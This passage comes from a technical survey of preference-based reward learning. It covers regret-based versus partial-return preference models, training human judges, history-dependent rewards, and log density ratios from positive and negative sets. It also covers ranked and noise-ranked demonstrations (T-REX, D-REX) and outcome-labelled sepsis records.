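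$$\rho=\sum_t\left[V^*(s_t)-Q^*(s_t,a_t)\right],\qquad P(1\succ2)=\sigma(\rho_2-\rho_1).$$

If actions have certain results, the intermediate values cancel and

$$\rho=V^*(s_{\text{start}})-\left[G+V^*(s_{\text{end}})\right],$$

where $G$ is the partial return. Apart from its sign, this is the return of the segment after shaping with $V^*$ as the potential. Regret thus includes what the standard model leaves out, namely how good the situation was at the start and how good it is at the end.

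Two vans on a grid both start six steps from their destination, and each step has a reward of −1. One drives two steps towards the destination and the other drives two steps away. Both partial returns are −2, so the standard model predicts that the judge is indifferent. The first van ends four steps from the destination, with a regret of $-6-(-2-4)=0$. The second ends eight steps away, with a regret of $-6-(-2-8)=4$. The regret model therefore predicts a 98% chance that the judge prefers the first van.

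The two models can also rank segments in opposite orders. Knox and colleagues compare a car that is speeding towards a wall when the clip ends with one that escapes a crash with only a scrape. The scrape has already reduced the second car's reward, but the coming crash has not yet reduced the first car's, so the first car has the higher sum.

The accumulated-reward and regret models agree on complete trajectories that start in the same state and involve no chance. They therefore disagree mainly about clips, but also about complete trajectories that start in different states. A feeding attempt that begins with the person's head turned away may earn a low return even if the arm does as well as it can, and only the regret model accounts for the difficult start.

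Knox and colleagues prove that regret-based answers are enough to recover the best policies, given unlimited answers to every possible pair of segments of a given length. Optimal segments have zero regret and all others have positive regret, so the optimal ones rank highest. These segments show which actions are optimal in each state, so any reward that reproduces the ranking must have the same best policies. The proof holds even if the judge makes no errors, and it also holds under constant shifts in reward or an unknown discount on later rewards. For the standard model, they show that constant shifts and error-free answers can each prevent recovery, as can an unknown discount when segments are one step long.

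The result depends heavily on the judge knowing the solution to the planning problem, because the judge's answers must reflect it. Someone who cannot tell whether a robot's detour was necessary cannot give such answers. The computation is also harder, because $V^*$ depends on the reward that the program is trying to learn. Knox and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and they estimate in advance how much of each feature a range of policies would accumulate from each state. For any candidate weights, the program can then calculate each policy's total reward from a state and estimate $V^*$ as a softened maximum over the policies.

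### The delivery experiment

To find out which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to judge segments of a delivery van's driving on a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 and hitting a sheep lost 50, and either ended the episode. Each move lost 1 on ordinary road and 2 on brick, while coins added 1 and roadblocks took away 1. The workers learned these values as dollar amounts and drove the van themselves, then each judged 40 to 50 pairs of segments. After removing people who misunderstood the task or preferred hitting a sheep, the researchers had 1,812 answers from 50 people.

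The researchers knew the true reward, so they could test the two models directly, fitting only a scale factor. On held-out answers, the average cross-entropy loss was 0.62 for the standard model and 0.57 for the regret model, compared with 0.69 for guessing. Both models leave much unexplained, though some of the remaining loss comes from ties, which have a loss of at least 0.69 each under any model. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people still tended to favour the segment that improved the van's prospects more, with rank correlations of at least 0.3.

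Rewards learned with the regret model also led to near-optimal driving more often than those learned with the standard model when each set had roughly 18 to 90 answers. Both models always reached that level with about 180 answers or more. These results include extra pairs that the researchers collected specifically to address the standard model's problem with the constant. Without those pairs, the standard model did worse than driving at random.

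The grid was designed to make the best route hard to see, which should have put the regret model at a disadvantage. Still, this was one small task whose rewards people had learned in dollars. The result is strong evidence that people consider where a segment leads, but weaker evidence that regret describes how they would judge a robot arm feeding someone.

### Bringing judges into line with the model

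A designer can also keep the simpler model and change how people answer. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested three ways of doing this on the delivery task. They showed each segment's partial return or regret beside it, trained people to calculate one of these quantities, or changed only the question. Instead of the neutral "Which path do you prefer?", they asked either which path had better immediate outcomes, to encourage judgement by partial return, or which path reflected better decision-making, to encourage judgement by regret.

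The table gives the percentage of answers that matched the intended model when the model always picks the segment with the better score.

| Intervention | Intended model | Control group | Influenced group |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Quantity displayed | Partial return | 48.6 | 75.3 |
| Quantity displayed | Regret | 55.9 | 75.8 |
| Training | Partial return | 53.7 | 75.5 |
| Training | Regret | 68.8 | 75.4 |
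| Training, then a new task | Partial return | 60.0 | 86.3 |
| Training, then a new task | Regret | 72.9 | 72.6 |
| Different question | Partial return | 54.8 | 65.2 |
| Different question | Regret | 69.9 | 68.7 |

Showing people the quantity had a large effect, but this requires the true reward, so it is only a proof of concept. Training is more practical. People learned to work out the quantity and then practised on 18 pairs, with feedback on 12 of them. Those trained to judge by partial return continued to do so in a new game with spaceships and different rewards, although the reported significance of that gain in accuracy ranges from $p<0.01$ to $p=0.049$. Training in regret did not carry over to the new game. The researchers attribute this to fatigue, and people in that group did report more difficulty concentrating. Changing the question moved people modestly towards partial return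 but not measurably towards regret. Christiano and colleagues' instruction to judge only the events in a clip was an informal version of the same idea.

In the experiments on training and wording, regret matched 69 to 73% of the answers from the control groups, whom nobody had tried to influence, compared with 54 to 60% for partial return. People trained to judge by partial return could follow the rule, but they rated their agreement with it at only 4.2 out of 7, compared with 6.3 for regret.

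These experiments had only nine or ten people per group, except where the quantity was displayed. The researchers excluded 19 of 49 participants in the training experiment and 33 of 60 in the wording experiment for poor understanding or inattention. In the training experiment, they excluded nine people each from the control and partial-return groups but only one from the regret group, so the groups may differ in more than their training.

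Closer agreement with the model did not always produce a better reward. On the original task, people trained in partial return gave answers that matched the standard model well, yet the rewards learned from those answers often led to poor driving. The researchers suspected that the undetermined constant was the cause, because the data had too few pairs in which one van reached the destination early and the other drove on. After they added 50 such pairs, labelled by a program, the standard model produced near-optimal driving more often.

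### Near-duplicate alternatives

The exponential rule itself can also give too much probability to a behaviour that appears in many similar recordings. Suppose that an arm can bring the spoon equally well from the left or the right, and a person has to choose between one recording of each. The rule gives each a probability of one half. If we add nine more recordings of the left approach that differ from the first by a few millimetres, the total probability of the left approach rises to 10/11, or 91%. A person with no preference between the sides would probably still choose the right about half the time.

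*LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee et al., 2020) raises this problem for models of human movement, where every trajectory has countless near-copies. Its method reduces a trajectory's weight according to how many similar ones are available. If the ten left approaches count as identical, each gets a tenth of its former weight, and the two sides have equal weight again.

This matters most when a program treats a demonstration as a choice from all possible movements, or when a judge picks the best of several recordings. With only two options, each is the other's only neighbour, so the correction reduces both weights by the same factor and cancels. Similarity still matters for pairs because it makes differences easier to see. If 99% of people prefer the cleaner of two feeds that differ only by one dropped morsel, the implied difference in return is 4.6. If the same morsel separates two feeds that differ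 in many other ways, people may answer almost at random, which implies a difference near zero. In the standard model, the same reward for the morsel has to account for both results.

### Rewards that depend on history

The standard formula also assumes that a step is worth the same whatever came before it. A person being fed may welcome a second spoonful if they have swallowed the first, but find it unpleasant if they haven't. If the recorded state includes only the positions of the spoon and the head, the two situations look identical.

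Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, keep the sum but let each reward depend on a hidden state $h$, which summarises the history so far:

$$G=\sum_t r(s_t,a_t,h_{t+1}),\qquad h_{t+1}=\delta(h_t,s_t,a_t).$$

The function $\delta$ updates the summary after each step, and the program has to learn it together with the reward. The hidden state may represent something in the world that the recording omits, such as whether the mouth is empty. It may also represent something about the judge, such as a mood or a tendency to remember an experience mainly by its most intense moment and its end. If it represents something about the judge, an accurate reward model would reproduce the judge's bias, which a designer may not want.

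The researchers tested the idea on five simulated tasks. In one, an agent earned reward in a treasure zone only if it had already collected a key, but its recorded state contained only its position. They compared a network that scored each step independently with recurrent networks, which carry memory between steps. On this task, the mean squared error in predicting returns was 7.76 for the independent network and 0.39 for their preferred recurrent network. A program supplied the true return of each whole trajectory as its training label, so the results show that a recurrent network can recover rewards that depend on earlier steps when the data is informative, but not how well it could do so from people's pairwise comparisons.

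Even with the true reward, agents that could see only the ordinary state performed poorly because they could not tell whether they held the key. The researchers therefore gave their agents the learned hidden state as well as the learned reward. With the preferred network, these agents performed nearly as well as agents given the true hidden state, and did better on two tasks.

A comparison from the key task suggests that a network can predict returns better without giving better rewards for individual steps. Another recurrent network predicted returns slightly better than the preferred one, with an error of 0.36. But it had learned to predict only totals, so the researchers had to calculate each step's reward from the change in its running prediction. The error of those rewards was 0.010, about ten times the preferred network's and hardly better than the independent network's 0.011.

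### Training on sums and using single steps

The standard method has a similar weakness, because a comparison does not show which steps decided it, yet the policy usually learns from the rewards of single steps. Rewards of 3, 0 and 0 for three steps would explain a preference as well as rewards of 1, 0 and 2, since both add up to 3, and many such assignments may fit a limited data set.

*PAWS* avoids relying on single steps. Following Knox and colleagues, it learns an advantage function $A(s,a)$, which estimates minus the regret of each action, by applying the usual loss to sums over segments. It then trains the policy to imitate the recorded actions, giving every action in a segment $\tau$ the same weight,

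$$w(\tau)=\exp\!\left(\frac{A(\tau)}{\lambda}\right),\qquad A(\tau)=\sum_tA(s_t,a_t).$$

A large $\lambda$ gives all segments, including bad ones, almost equal weight, while a small $\lambda$ gives most of the weight to a few. The program chooses $\lambda$ so that the effective number of segments, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, matches a set target. For example, four segments with weights 1, 1, 0 and 0 count as two. For the robot-arm tasks, the researchers set the target to 10% of the data.

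On ten simulated robot-arm tasks with 500 comparisons, the method succeeded in 78% of trials on average, compared with 74% for the best competing method and 57% for imitating all the recordings without using preferences. With 50 comparisons, it succeeded in 51 to 52% of trials, against 50% for the best competitor. In a more direct test, the researchers kept the same kind of advantage function but weighted each action by its own estimated advantage. With 500 comparisons, success fell from 78% to 67% or 63%, depending on the type of network. They also trained the advantage function on 64-step segments and shortened only the segments used to update the policy. Success fell from 78% with 64-step segments to 64% with eight-step segments.

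Most of the labels came from a program that preferred segments whose actions a well-trained policy was more likely to take, so it in effect followed the regret model. In a small test, ten human participants each compared 50 pairs on two tasks. On the door-opening task, the better version of *PAWS* succeeded in 86% of trials and the best competitor in 77%. On the button-pressing task, the difference was two percentage points, well within the margin of error.

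The recordings also suited the method because they came from four policies of different quality. A segment therefore tended to be good or bad throughout, and giving all its actions the same weight did little harm. The researchers expect weights for single actions to work better if quality varies at random from step to step. A feed that approaches the mouth perfectly and then tips the spoon is difficult for *PAWS*, which gives the careful approach and the spill the same weight.

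## What the score measures when positives are compared with negatives

These difficulties all concern a judge who compares individual trajectories. Set-based pairs involve no such judge, so the fit may have no latent reward to recover. The way a program draws the pairs determines what the fit recovers instead.

### The log density ratio

Let $p_+(\tau)$ be the probability of drawing trajectory $\tau$ from the positives and $p_-(\tau)$ the probability of drawing it from the negatives. For each training pair, the program independently draws one trajectory from each source and records the positive as the winner.

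Suppose that two particular trajectories, $a$ and $b$, turn up together in a pair. Either $a$ came from the positives and $b$ from the negatives, which has probability $p_+(a)\,p_-(b)$, or it was the other way round, which has probability $p_+(b)\,p_-(a)$. By Bayes' rule, the probability that $a$ is the recorded winner is

$$P(a\succ b)=\frac{p_+(a)\,p_-(b)}{p_+(a)\,p_-(b)+p_+(b)\,p_-(a)}.$$

Dividing the top and bottom by $p_+(a)\,p_-(b)$ turns this into

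$$P(a\succ b)=\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{p_+(a)}{p_-(a)}-\log\frac{p_+(b)}{p_-(b)}\right).$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the log density ratio as the score. Pukdee and colleagues prove this result for trajectories that share a starting situation. Comparisons determine the score only up to an additive constant, which may differ between starting situations.

The score measures how typical a trajectory is of the positives rather than the negatives, which may not match how good it is. Suppose that 60% of the positives are tidy feeds and 2% are exceptionally smooth ones. Whoever sorted the recordings missed a few good feeds, so 6% of the negatives are tidy feeds and 0.5% are exceptionally smooth ones. The ratio of positive to negative shares is 10 for tidy feeds and 4 for smooth ones, so their scores are 2.30 and 1.39. A judge would probably prefer the smooth feed, but the best-fitting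 model gives the tidy one a 71% chance of being preferred.

Being common among the positives is not enough for a high score either. A behaviour that makes up 40% of both sets scores 0, while one that makes up 0.1% of the positives and 0.001% of the negatives scores 4.6.

For the score to equal some measure of quality $q(\tau)$, apart from a constant, the sets have to satisfy

$$p_+(\tau)\propto e^{q(\tau)}\,p_-(\tau).$$

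For differences in score to match differences in quality, the ratio of a trajectory's frequency among the positives to its frequency among the negatives must grow by a factor of $e$ with each extra unit of quality. Pukdee and colleagues use this relation to construct data with a known target score. If a designer only needs the right ranking, the ratio only has to rise with quality. Positives collected because they show the intended behaviour may not meet even this weaker condition.

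The theorem also has a converse. If the win probabilities in a data set follow the Bradley-Terry formula, some pair of independent sources would produce the same probabilities. The negatives can come from any distribution that gives every trajectory a nonzero probability, and the positives from that distribution reweighted by $e^{r(\tau)}$. For a judge who prefers $a$ to $b$ three times out of four, the negatives could contain the two equally often and the positives in a ratio of three to one. It is therefore impossible to tell from the win probabilities alone whether the data came from a judge with a latent reward or from a pair of sources.

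### When no score fits

Independence fails if someone makes each positive by correcting a particular negative, because the two then share everything that the correction left alone. Pukdee and colleagues give this as a warning sign that the Bradley-Terry model may be wrong for the data. They also show what the fit recovers in such a case. If $\omega_{ab}$ is the true probability that $a$ wins when it meets $b$, the expected loss is

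$$L=C+Z\;\mathbb{E}_{\{a,b\}}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\omega_{ab}\,\big\|\,\sigma(r(a)-r(b))\big)\Big],$$

where $C$ and $Z$ do not depend on the scores. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero if the two probabilities agree and grows as they move apart. The average runs over pairs in proportion to how often they occur in the data. Minimising the loss therefore finds the closest match that any set of scores can achieve, which statisticians call a projection onto the model.

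The best-fitting scores can rank two items in the opposite order from their direct comparison. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives an example with three items in which A beats B and A beats C, each with log odds of $\varepsilon$, and B beats C with log odds of $5\varepsilon$. If each pair occurs equally often and $\varepsilon$ is small, the fitted scores are about $8\varepsilon/3$ for A, $10\varepsilon/3$ for B and 0 for C. B scores higher than A because of its large advantage over C. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, A beats B 52.5% of the time, but the model predicts 48.3%. The ranking also depends on how often each pair is compared. Under the same approximation, A would score higher than B if the A–B pair occurred more than twice as often as each of the others.

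Pukdee and colleagues tested the projection on synthetic data with 16 items. They took preferences that followed the Bradley-Terry formula and added circular ones, in which A gains against B, B against C and C against A. They balanced the additions so that the best-fitting scores stayed the same. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the typical error in estimating those scores fell from 0.25 to 0.07, much as it did without the circular preferences. The average error in the predicted win probabilities fell only from 0.10 to 0.07, compared with 0.07 to 0.03 on the original data, because no scores could reproduce the circular preferences.

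*A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) likewise treats preference learning as estimating a probability distribution. In its synthetic experiments, the procedure fails when annotators do not behave as the model assumes. The paper also argues that a rough estimate may be enough to steer a model in the right direction, even with too few comparisons to recover the whole distribution.

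### Margin and connectivity

Even when the formula holds, a finite number of comparisons gives only an estimate of the scores. Pukdee and colleagues identify two properties that affect how often the estimated scores rank a pair correctly.

The margin of a pair is the difference between its target scores. The estimated order is correct whenever the error in the estimated difference is smaller than the margin, so pairs with large margins tolerate more error.

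Connectivity describes how well the training comparisons constrain the scores that matter later. Let $f$ and $g$ be two candidate reward models, and let $\Delta f=f(a)-f(b)$. The connectivity is

$$\lambda=\inf_{f,g}\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{training pairs}}\big[(\Delta f-\Delta g)^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{test pairs}}\big[(\Delta f-\Delta g)^2\big]}.$$

A value near zero means that two candidates can agree on almost all the training pairs and still disagree on the test pairs. The upper bound on the expected squared error is proportional to $1/\lambda$.

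One experiment replaced the target scores with evenly spaced ones in the same order, which made the smallest margin as large as possible. Accuracy improved most when there were few comparisons, and the gain was largest for pairs whose original scores were close.

They then kept the target score and varied the negatives, choosing positives to match each time. Connectivity was about 3.3 when they drew negatives uniformly. It fell to 0.03 when almost all the negatives had very low target scores, and to 0.006 when almost all had very high ones. Accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy. So a set entirely of obvious failures or entirely of near-misses is a poor basis for ranking everything else.

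Large margins and high connectivity can also conflict. Multiplying the target scores by a larger factor increased the margins but reduced connectivity, because the positives and negatives then had less in common. Choosing negatives to raise connectivity helped only when the margins were already large.

The researchers trained four simple reward models on real data, each on 10,000 comparisons of responses from a different collection, written by language models or humans. They tested all four models on responses from UltraFeedback, a collection about following general instructions, and treated another reward model's judgements as the correct answers.

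| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (×10⁻⁴) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8 |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4 |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2 |

SHP did better than HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF despite its smaller margins. This fits the theory, since those two collections concentrate on safety. But UltraFeedback would probably have come first in any case, because the training and test data came from the same collection. PKU-SafeRLHF slightly outperformed HH-RLHF even though it had the lowest connectivity. The results can illustrate the theory, but four data sets are too few to test it properly.

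### When the score is a sum over steps

The theorem gives each trajectory a single score, whereas the standard reward model adds up a reward for each step. Such a sum can match the log density ratio exactly if each set comes from one policy and both policies run in the same environment. The probability that a policy $\pi$ produces a trajectory is

$$p(\tau)=\rho(s_1)\prod_t \pi(a_t\mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t),$$

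where $\rho$ is the probability of the starting state and $P$ describes how the environment responds to an action. Both sets share $\rho$ and $P$, so these cancel in the ratio:

$$\log\frac{p_+(\tau)}{p_-(\tau)}=\sum_t\log\frac{\pi_+(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_-(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

The score for each step is the logarithm of how many times more likely the intended policy is than the negative policy to take that action in that state.

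A patrol robot turns left or right at each step. The intended policy chooses each direction with probability 0.5, so that nobody can predict the route, while the negative policy turns left with probability 0.9. A left turn scores $\log(0.5/0.9)\approx-0.59$, and a right turn scores $\log(0.5/0.1)\approx1.61$. The scores over two steps are as follows.

| Turns | Probability under the intended policy | Probability under the negative policy | Score |
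|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Left, left | 0.25 | 0.81 | −1.18 |
| Left, right | 0.25 | 0.09 | 1.02 |
| Right, left | 0.25 | 0.09 | 1.02 |
| Right, right | 0.25 | 0.01 | 3.22 |

Dividing the second column by the third and taking logarithms gives the same scores as adding up the turns.

The intended policy produces all four routes equally often, but their scores differ by as much as 4.4. A right turn scores higher only because the negative policy seldom makes one. The intended policy averages 0.51 per step, while a robot that always turned right would average 1.61, even though its route would be completely predictable. These scores are the correct log density ratios, so the reward model has made no error.

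Because all the routes are equally long, rewards of 0 and 2.20 would fit just as well.

The cancellation depends on how the positive and negative sets were built. If most positive feeding trajectories began with the person's head facing forward and most negative ones did not, the term $\log(\rho_+(s_1)/\rho_-(s_1))$ remains, and an easy start raises the arm's score. Pairing trajectories from the same start removes this term. Picking out the successes from one policy's recordings also selects for lucky responses by the environment, so $P$ no longer cancels unless the environment is deterministic. If the negative set mixes several policies, the score generally no longer splits into a sum over steps.

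Pukdee and colleagues note that the log density ratio resembles the implicit reward in direct preference optimisation, a method for training language models without a separate reward model. That reward is a constant times the logarithm of the ratio between the probability under the model being trained and the probability under a fixed reference model.

### Sets that do not overlap

The ratio is finite only if both sources can produce the trajectory. If the negative policy turned right in 1% of steps instead of 10%, a right turn would score 3.91. At 0.1% it would score 6.21, and if the negative policy never turned right, the score would be infinite. Pukdee and colleagues avoid this case in their error bounds by limiting scores to a fixed range.

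Positions and forces in recordings vary continuously, so two trajectories almost never match exactly. A finite set of positives will therefore almost certainly share no trajectory with a finite set of negatives, even if both sources can produce the same behaviour. A reward model can then estimate a ratio only by treating similar trajectories as instances of the same behaviour.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, discuss the related problem that preference data sets have too few comparisons to estimate a separate score for each language-model response. Estimating separate scores for $N$ responses would take on the order of $N\log N$ comparisons or more, but a typical data set has $N/2$, because each response usually appears in only one comparison. Training works only because the network predicts scores from features that the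 responses share.

A flexible enough network can also score every recorded positive above every recorded negative. The gap between their scores then keeps growing during training. Its final size depends on regularisation, meaning anything that limits how closely the model fits its training data, such as penalising large parameters or stopping training early.

Suppose a feature equals 1 for every positive and 0 for every negative, and the reward model multiplies it by a weight $w$. The loss per pair is $\log(1+e^{-w})$, which keeps falling as $w$ grows. Adding a penalty of $\lambda w^2/2$ gives a best weight of about 1.6 for $\lambda=0.1$, 3.4 for $\lambda=0.01$ and 5.2 for $\lambda=0.001$. The positives and negatives are the same in all three cases, so the gap between their scores changes only because the penalty does.

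Regularisation also affects which features the score uses. If a lamp happened to be on in every positive recording and off in every negative one, it would separate the two sets just as well as food delivery does. With one weight for each feature, the penalty is smallest when the two weights are equal. A trajectory with the lamp on and no food delivered would then get half the credit of a successful feed.

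Żołna, Novikov and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience*, studied this kind of overfitting in simulated robot tasks. They trained a classifier to tell camera images of expert demonstrations from images in a much larger set of unlabelled recordings, and used its output, a number between 0 and 1, as the reward. Because the expert set is so small, the classifier can minimise its loss by memorising those images and assigning 0 to everything else, including successful moments in the unlabelled recordings. To make this harder, they randomly altered the training images and trained the classifier on only half of the unlabelled recordings.

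The researchers compared policies trained on this reward with policies trained on a flat reward of 1 for every expert image and 0 for every other image, as a completely overfitted classifier would give. Each episode had 400 steps, and the true return counted the steps in which the task was solved. On the Slide task, the average true return was 58 with the flat reward, 173 with the regularised classifier and 312 with the true reward. On a stacking task, the figures were 208, 232 and 300, in the same order. Each figure averages only three training runs, and the researchers imitated an overfitted classifier instead of training one. Still, a reward that separates the two sets perfectly can be much less useful than one that generalises between similar situations.

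### Binary classifiers and noise-contrastive estimation

An ordinary binary classifier looks at one trajectory at a time and estimates the probability that it came from the positive set. If the classifier computes this probability as $\sigma(f(\tau))$, the best value of $f$ is

$$f(\tau)=\log\frac{p_+(\tau)}{p_-(\tau)}+\log\frac{n_+}{n_-},$$

where $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of positives and negatives. With enough data and a sufficiently flexible network, it therefore recovers the same log density ratio as the Bradley-Terry fit. It has the same trouble with sets that do not overlap.

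The classifier also determines the constant. With 50 positives and 200 negatives, the second term is −1.39, so a trajectory that is equally typical of both sets gets a probability of 0.2, the share of positives in the data. A Bradley-Terry score has an arbitrary zero point, so it can't be read as a probability on its own. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) therefore recommends a separate calibration step if an application, such as a safety filter, needs the probability that a response is correct.

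Leaving the constant free can be an advantage. If the program pairs only trajectories with the same starting situation, the Bradley-Terry loss does not depend on how common that situation is in each set. A classifier that takes the starting situation as input will use the difference in frequency between the sets, and may give a poor feed a high score because it began in a situation common among the positives. The two methods can also rank trajectories differently if the network is too simple to represent the log density ratio, since the classifier is trained to minimise errors on single trajectories and the Bradley-Terry model on pairs.

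Sun and colleagues argue that the Bradley-Terry loss is unnecessary for many purposes. Choosing the best of several responses with a reward model requires only the right order, which any increasing transformation of the true reward preserves. They propose using ordinary classifiers instead, and report that these work well across more than 12,000 training runs with six language models and two data sets.

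Their argument applies to scores for whole responses, but not to sums of step rewards. Suppose one trajectory has step rewards of 4 and 0, and another has 1.6 and 1.6. The first has the higher return, 4 against 3.2. Applying the logistic function to each step reward, as a classifier does to output a probability, gives totals of 1.48 and 1.66, which reverses the order. A designer who trains a classifier on single steps and wants its rewards to add up to a log density ratio should therefore use $f$ rather than the probability.

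Noise-contrastive estimation, which Gutmann and Hyvärinen introduced in 2010, uses the same classifier to estimate the probability distribution behind a set of data. They train the classifier to distinguish the data from artificial noise with a known distribution. Adding a point's log probability under the noise distribution to its log density ratio then gives its log probability under the data distribution.

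For the patrol robot, the negative policy serves as the noise. Adding $\log 0.9$ to the score of a left turn gives $-0.59-0.11\approx-0.69$, and adding $\log 0.1$ to the score of a right turn gives $1.61-2.30=-0.69$. Both equal $\log 0.5$, so the correction recovers the intended policy and removes the preference for right turns. A designer can make this correction only if they know how likely the negative policy was to take each action, and a collection of failed attempts usually doesn't include those probabilities.

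## Building the two sets from judgements, rankings and outcomes

Designers usually have recordings and some indication of their quality, such as a ranking, a medical outcome or the identity of the operator. They rarely have two known policies to sample from. The indication of quality determines which recordings lose the comparisons, and therefore what the fitted score measures.

### Ranked demonstrations

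A ranking contains more information than a division into two sets. Sorting twelve recordings into six good and six bad ones gives 36 pairs, while ranking all twelve gives 66. The extra 30 pairs compare good recordings with each other and bad ones with each other.

*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduces T-REX, a method that learns from such rankings. It takes recorded trajectories ranked from worst to best, without the demonstrator's actions, and fits a reward for each step with the Bradley-Terry loss. The purpose is to outperform the demonstrator. Earlier methods looked for a reward under which the demonstrations appear nearly optimal, which ties the result to the demonstrator's own level. A reward of zero everywhere makes any demonstration optimal, but it is inconsistent with even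 a single strict preference.

A handful of demonstrations gives few pairs of whole trajectories, so T-REX compares segments. It draws one segment at random from each of two trajectories and labels the one from the higher-ranked trajectory as the winner. Nine trajectories of 1,000 steps give 36 pairs of whole trajectories, but over 32 million pairs of 50-step segments. Some labels are wrong because a low-ranked trajectory can include a good segment, and the method relies on these errors averaging out.

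The researchers tested T-REX on Atari games and on three simulated robots that had to run forwards without falling. For the robots, they saved a policy about 100 times during its training, recorded one trajectory from each version and ranked the trajectories by true return. They kept only poor ones, such as the worst 9, 12 or 24 for one robot, and trained the reward model on 5,000 random pairs of trajectory segments. Across the robots and games, the resulting policies often performed more than twice as well as the best demonstration. For the robots, the reward also included a standard penalty on joint torques, but training on that penalty alone produced no forward movement.

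T-REX also worked when the ranking contained considerable errors. One variant used no human ranking and treated a learner's later attempts as better than its earlier ones.

### Rankings from added noise

Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, showed how to produce a ranking from unranked demonstrations. Their method, D-REX, has four steps:

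1. Train a policy to copy the demonstrator's actions, a technique known as behavioural cloning.
2. Run that policy with several levels of random noise and record a batch of trajectories at each level.
3. Count every trajectory as better than every trajectory with more noise.
4. Fit a reward with T-REX and train a new policy on it.

The trajectory with more noise therefore loses the comparison, whatever happens in it. The method assumes that the demonstrator does better than a random policy and that performance keeps falling as noise increases. If food lands on the floor more often at higher noise levels, the reward model learns to penalise spills. The colour of the wall is the same at every noise level, so it should get no weight.

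The paper also proves a condition under which a learned reward leads to better behaviour than the demonstrator's. It covers rewards that are weighted sums of features, with the absolute weights adding up to at most 1. Let $\epsilon$ be the largest error of the learned reward in any state, $\gamma$ the discount on later rewards, and $\epsilon_\Phi$ the largest difference between the feature totals of the new policy and those of the best one. The new policy is sure to beat the demonstrator if

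$$\text{demonstrator's shortfall from the best return}>\epsilon_\Phi+\frac{2\epsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, the last term is 2. The guarantee therefore covers only demonstrators with enough room for improvement.

Each strict preference also rules out some of the possible weights. If every comparison cut the remaining weights at random, seven comparisons would be enough to eliminate 99% of them. Noisy trajectories do not give random cuts, and Brown and colleagues offer noise only as a practical substitute. In their experiments on simulated robots and Atari games, D-REX outperformed standard imitation methods and could significantly surpass the demonstrator.

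In their feeding experiment, Tien and colleagues used noise to produce varied trajectories but took the preferences from the true reward. They also tried trajectories from successive stages of training, as in T-REX, and found that noise gave similar or better policies. This supports using noise to vary the trajectories, but the experiment did not test using noise to label them. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) objects that performance may not fall steadily with noise in more complex domains. For instance, a little noise might free an arm that has caught on a wheelchair, and the label would then be backwards.

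With a single noise level, the method reduces to two sets, with demonstrations as positives and noisy copies as negatives. Brown and colleagues note that two earlier methods, which compared demonstrations with random or slightly disturbed trajectories, are examples of this case. These negatives mostly show clumsy behaviour. Noise is unlikely to produce a smooth, competent shortcut, so the reward model may never learn to penalise one.

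### Demonstrations against the agent's own attempts

In their Atari experiments, Ibarz and colleagues counted every human demonstration as better than every attempt by the agent, so labelling these pairs required no extra judgement.

As the agent improves, its good attempts become false negatives. The reward model can still reduce its loss by detecting habits that distinguish human play, such as pauses or unnecessary movements, and the agent then earns reward for copying them. But people also compared clips while the agent trained, and those comparisons could be used to rank the agent's attempts.

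Brown and colleagues, whose T-REX is a rival method, report that the agents often performed much worse than the demonstrator despite thousands of such questions. They attribute this to a separate part of the training, which pushed the agent to value the demonstrator's actions above all alternatives. The poor results are therefore weak evidence against the assumption about who wins.

### Patients sorted by outcome

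Hospital records include a label that no judge has to add, namely what happened to the patient. Islam (2026), in *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments*, uses it to learn treatment policies for septic shock, in which an infection leads to a life-threatening fall in blood pressure. He divides the records by the patient's risk before treatment and by the outcome:

| Before treatment | Positive set | Negative set |
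|---|---|---|
| At risk of shock | Overcame the risk | Stayed at risk and went into shock |
| Not at risk | Remained stable | Deteriorated into shock |

The negative set thus contains two kinds of deterioration. Every positive record forms a pair with every negative one, and the program maximises

$$\sum_{i\in\text{positives}}\;\sum_{j\in\text{negatives}}w_iw_j\log\sigma(J_i-J_j),\qquad J=\sum_t w_t\,r_t .$$

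Here $w_i$ and $w_j$ are weights for whole records, and $J$ is a return in which each decision has its own weight $w_t$. The reward $r_t$ depends on which cluster of similar patient states and which cluster of similar treatment behaviour the decision falls into. Islam restricts each reward parameter to between −1 and 1, which stops the gap between the two sets' scores from growing without limit.

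The weight $w_t$ is the product of two numbers. The first is the decision's share of the credit for the record's estimated overall quality. A statistical model divides this credit so that similar decisions in similar states get similar shares. The second is how often clinicians chose the same action for similar patients in the same group, estimated from the 15 nearest records. As written, the formula gives better decisions more credit in both sets, so in the negative set the decisions that look best count most towards the return that training pushes down.

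The main assumption is that the outcome shows how good the treatment was, but patients can go into shock despite good care. The label also depends partly on the treatment. A hospital stay counted as septic shock if it had a matching diagnostic code and either persistent low blood pressure or any use of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. A doctor's decision to give the drug could therefore help put a record in the negative set.

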